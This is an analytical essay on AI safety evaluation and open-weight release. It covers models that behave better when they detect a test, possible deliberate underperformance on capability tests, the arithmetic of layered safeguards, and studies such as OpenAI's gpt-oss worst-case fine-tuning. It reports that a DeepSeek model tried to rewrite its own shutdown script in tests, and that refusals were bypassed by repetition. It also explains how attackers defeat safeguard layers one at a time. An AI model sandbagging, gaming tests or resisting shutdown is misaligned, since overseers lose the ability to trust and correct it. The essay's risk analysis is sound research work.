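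Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of high-stakes situations where it detects no signs of a test, and never where it does. If it detects no such signs in any of 50 test scenarios, the chance that it behaves well in all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against such a model. If it detects signs of a test in 95% of the scenarios, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of them, and the chance of a clean result is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. A well-behaved model would also produce a clean result, so the test hardly distinguishes the two.

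A model can behave better in tests than in real use without having a hidden plan. It may have learned in training to be cautious when a dilemma looks artificial, and real situations may not resemble those dilemmas enough to trigger the same caution. Either way, the test overstates how well the model behaves. More realistic scenarios help only as long as the model fails to detect the remaining differences, and more capable models will probably detect more of them.

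The effect on tests of misuse is smaller. A dangerous answer is just as dangerous whether or not the request looked like a test to the model. But a refusal is weaker evidence if the model refused partly because the request looked like a test, since an attacker might make the same request look more like ordinary work.

Capability tests have a more serious problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested could do worse on purpose. Anthropic's first claim, about covert capabilities, has to account for this possibility. It also matters for Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement, which rested mainly on limited capability. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model hard on the dangerous task before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This makes it harder for a model to hide an ability but doesn't rule it out.

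Experience after release suffers less from this problem because real users give a model real tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's earlier case for Claude Opus 4.6, found several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low. Weeks of public use without a major incident had raised METR's confidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, similarly treats monitoring models during use and investigating incidents as necessary alongside audits before release.

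## How safeguards combine against a determined modifier

Every safeguard misses something, so developers layer several in the hope that one will stop what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers tend to fail together, and above all on whether the attacker can remove them.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a hosted model has refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each layer stops 90% of the harmful attempts that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that get past all three is

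0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Real layers are unlikely to be independent. A filter is usually a language model too, and Feng and colleagues found filters that had learned to treat apologetic wording as a sign of safety. If 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three layers share, and each layer lets through 10% of the rest, then about 5.1% of attempts get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001). That is 51 times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers were independent. Cutting each layer's 10% to 1% would only lower the total to about 5.0%. The developer would do better to add a layer that works differently, such as a review of the customer's account.

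Attempts can also resemble each other, which helps the defender. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI gives a formula for this, which it used to estimate how many tries a model would need to solve hacking puzzles. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *α* is 1 for independent attempts and lower for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons. With *p* at 0.001 and *k* at 1,000, the chance is 63% if *α* is 1 but only 3% if *α* is 0.5. Repeating one trick a thousand times therefore gains an attacker little, and varying the trick gains more.

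Attackers gain most if they can beat the layers one at a time. If there are three layers and each takes 10 attempts on average to beat, an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request, and can reuse what worked against each one, needs about 30 attempts to get past all three. Having to beat all three at once would take 1,000. A provider can make the layer-by-layer approach harder by sending the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request.

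These calculations assume that the layers are in place. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without either filter, leaving only the refusal training, which lets through one attempt in ten. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. External safeguards can also affect a model's own misbehaviour. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails and 40% of the time without them. The 40% figure applies to anyone who runs the downloaded weights without adding guardrails.

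Protections inside the weights also combine differently from independent filters, whose failure rates multiply. An attacker can remove the protections one after another on a private copy, so their costs add up. If removing the refusals costs $5 and assembling the missing knowledge costs $200,000, the total is $200,005. The refusals add almost nothing, and the whole set is about as strong as the protection that costs the most to defeat. There may be exceptions if removing one protection makes another harder to remove, but the staged attack on filtered models worked by dealing with each defence in turn.

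### Five scenarios

The table applies this to five situations. The amounts come from different tests and years, so they are only a rough guide.

| Scenario | Layers that remain | What a determined modifier must spend | Does any evidence show that the combination holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Refusal, filters, account reviews, repairs | Expert time: over 7 hours for one leading system in 2025, but under $300 for each of two systems in 2026 | For a while. Two systems withstood FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, but by December 2025 AISI had broken every system it had tested |
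| Hosted model with fine-tuning | The same, plus data screening, limits on training and tests of each new version | The price of the service, and effort to make harmful data look harmless | Only in part. Limits on training worked on a small model, but checks on single examples miss harm spread across many |
| Open weights protected by refusal | Refusal, sometimes hardened against tampering | Under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-weight model in 2024, or nothing if somebody has shared an altered copy | No. Every model in TamperBench became highly harmful |
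| Open weights lacking dangerous knowledge | Missing knowledge, plus refusal | Specialist documents, and either more training or a way to put them in the prompt | Only in part. Filtering slowed retraining in biology, but not staged attacks, and the evidence for hacking is weak |
| Stolen weights | Whatever the developer built into the weights | The theft, then about as much as for open weights | Not after the theft. Before it, security may stop criminals but probably not a capable government |

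A provider can keep all its layers of safeguards working, and repair them after a failure, only when it hosts the model. Even then, the evidence suggests that the safeguards delay an attacker rather than stop one permanently. No tested combination has held in the three scenarios where the attacker has the weights, though if the model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants, the attacker must at least find it elsewhere, because computing power alone can't supply it.

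A stolen model may contain more dangerous knowledge than one meant for release, because a developer that expects its filters to stay in place has less reason to remove that knowledge. But a thief may keep the copy private, whereas anyone can download a published model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

If no safeguard in published weights will hold, a developer can still argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss in August 2025, after trying to make the model as dangerous as possible.

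OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a great deal of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then took this role, using the company's best internal methods on the 120-billion-weight version. The model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. The rest of the study is about the model's abilities.

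For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. They compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. OpenAI had rated o3, a hosted model, below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The released gpt-oss scored about zero on long written questions about biological threats because it refused them. After fine-tuning, it beat the approximate expert score of 20% on those questions, but it still fell short of the experts' 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below o3 on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

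The hacking results were weaker. Training on 264 practice puzzles raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as misjudging time limits or dropping promising approaches too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker privately searching public code could make that many attempts, but on a live system somebody would probably notice.

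OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the release decision on two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised the model to that level. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, some open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Neither answer relies on the model's refusals, so the case for release rested on the model's limited ability rather than on safeguards.

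This is a much better test than measuring how often the released version refuses, but it has gaps. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small, its software tools were simple, and further pretraining on the documents it had filtered out might have produced larger gains. It also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss improved on them, which errs on the side of caution.

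The threshold for a High rating is a bigger problem, because OpenAI has not disclosed it. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. The six urgent recommendations included clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert score in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was a test of finding mistakes in protocols, so much of the case for calling o3 safe enough seemed to depend on that test. OpenAI also had to correct an early version of it, which had overestimated the models.

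METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited it to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge the release, or what might happen if a better-funded company retrained the model and published the result. The study is therefore good evidence that an attacker with a few million dollars could not push gpt-oss far beyond o3 in 2025, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether that level was safe.

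### Marginal risk

The card's second question is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway. If *R* is the expected harm, then

marginal risk = *R*(with the release) − *R*(without it).

If attackers can already download an equally good model, the two terms are nearly equal, and withholding another one protects almost nobody. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision.

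Judging each release only by the risk it adds to existing open models has a serious flaw over a series of decisions, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a danger score of 70 marks the point at which a model gives novices real help, the best open model scores 50, and every developer publishes only models that add at most 3 points. The seventh such release can reach 71 even though every developer followed the rule. OpenAI warned of this in its own study and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

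It also matters whether the baseline includes hosted models. If it does, a published model that equals the best hosted one may look like no advance, even though attackers could previously reach that ability only through filters, or not at all if the hosted model was invitation-only.

DeepSeek wrote a version of the marginal test into a policy that it posted on 3 December 2026. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the policy sorts models into three levels in each area of risk:

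- L1 models are weaker than the best existing open model. DeepSeek can publish their weights after routine evaluation.
- L2 models equal or beat the best open model but trail the leading models overall. They need a further analysis against defined red lines.
- L3 models equal or beat the leading models. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless the analysis shows an adequate safety margin, which the company records internally.

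DeepSeek rightly tests models intended for open release without the filters of its hosted service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that an internal ethics committee must approve open releases at level L2 or above. But a model's level depends on what other developers have released, so a model that is L3 today would become L1 once someone else published a better one, even though its abilities had not changed. 观察者网 also found that the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, so it is unclear how firm the policy is.

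### A rising baseline in 2026

In July 2026, the argument that open models add little marginal risk still seemed sound for hacking. NIST tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks, and it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. TechInformed notes that the evaluators had switched off the American models' outside safeguards, so the comparison measured ability rather than what a customer could obtain.

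The Decoder offers a possible reason for the gap. If a developer trains a model on Claude's answers, Anthropic's filters will have kept most advanced hacking out of them, so the new model can match Claude on ordinary tests without acquiring that skill. If this is right, filters on hosted models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open models, a benefit that calculations for a single service leave out.

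By the end of the year K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, though neither model completed AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI finds that open models still trail the closed frontier by about as much as before, but that they have become better at hacking. The danger can therefore grow even if the gap stays the same.

OpenAI made two arguments for releasing gpt-oss: the model was below a dangerous level, and similar models were already available. The first is much harder to make for K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities. The second still partly holds, since by Moonshot's own count a DeepSeek model was slightly better at exploiting known flaws. Moonshot can also publish abilities that Anthropic offers only by invitation and still meet its aim of not extending the "absolute frontier". In biology, the first argument had little margin even for gpt-oss. Weeks before releasing it, OpenAI had begun treating its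 hosted ChatGPT Agent as High, and it expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

### Whether to publish

Defenders of open release have other arguments besides the marginal one. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, lists as benefits private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. Much of the research on how refusal works also needed access to the weights. Moonshot argues, in an October report on ChinaTechNews, that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

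Open models appeal partly because they are cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. The lower price helps a hospital with a small security budget, but it also helps a criminal, who could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Each V4-Pro attempt was worth less, though, because the model was less capable on that test. Whether cheap access helps defence more than attack depends largely on how quickly people repair the flaws they find.

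Advocates of tiered release want to keep most of these benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open models in proportion to their demonstrated safety, using shared standards. Ordinary models would stay freely available. For a riskier model, vetted researchers might download the weights after applying for access, as they do with medical databases, or study the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

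The distinction between downloads and closed environments matters because downloaded weights can leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 99% with 500, so vetted downloads can work only for small groups. Özcan and colleagues also placed some hope in tamper-resistant training and unlearning, which they called early-stage, but both have done poorly in later tests. Their case for common standards has held up better. They point out that in 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on Opus 4 because of weapons risks, while DeepSeek openly published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

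Other critics doubt that any tier is safe for the most capable weights. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. That prompted the 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, which weighs the benefits of open models against such dangers. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that built-in guardrails offer open models little or no defence, because many developers add few of them and users can remove the rest. The strongest reason to withhold weights is that a developer can release them later but can't take them back once they are public.

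However, withholding models leaves everyone else dependent on a few companies and their governments, and one company's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes its models. Özcan and colleagues favour openness where it is safe, but accept that the safest policy may eventually be to keep some models from most of the world.

Governments may settle part of this. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. ChinaTechNews reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced they will reduce their advanced models' hacking ability.

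### Buying time

Even if every safeguard eventually fails, the delay it causes can be valuable. Open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, which AISI describes as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to prepare.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how fast defenders repair vulnerable systems. Suppose they repair 15% of those remaining each month. Then 52% are still vulnerable after 4 months, 32% after 7, and 20% after 10 (0.85¹⁰). Doubling the repair rate to 30% a month would leave 24% after 4 months, nearly as good as 10 months at the old rate. A developer that relies on delay therefore has a reason to fund repairs as well as filters.

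Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview together with an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to the research group Epoch AI. The head start soon shrank. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within weeks that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it.

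GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so its provider could filter requests and ban accounts. Sceptics argue that the alarm was exaggerated because GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about what happens once a model's weights are public. The more relevant date is November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

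The argument for buying time is strongest in hacking, where a software company can write and distribute a patch in days, although many users install it late or never. It is weaker in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software, and stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment can take years. A delay of a few months helps there only if governments have already started stockpiling.
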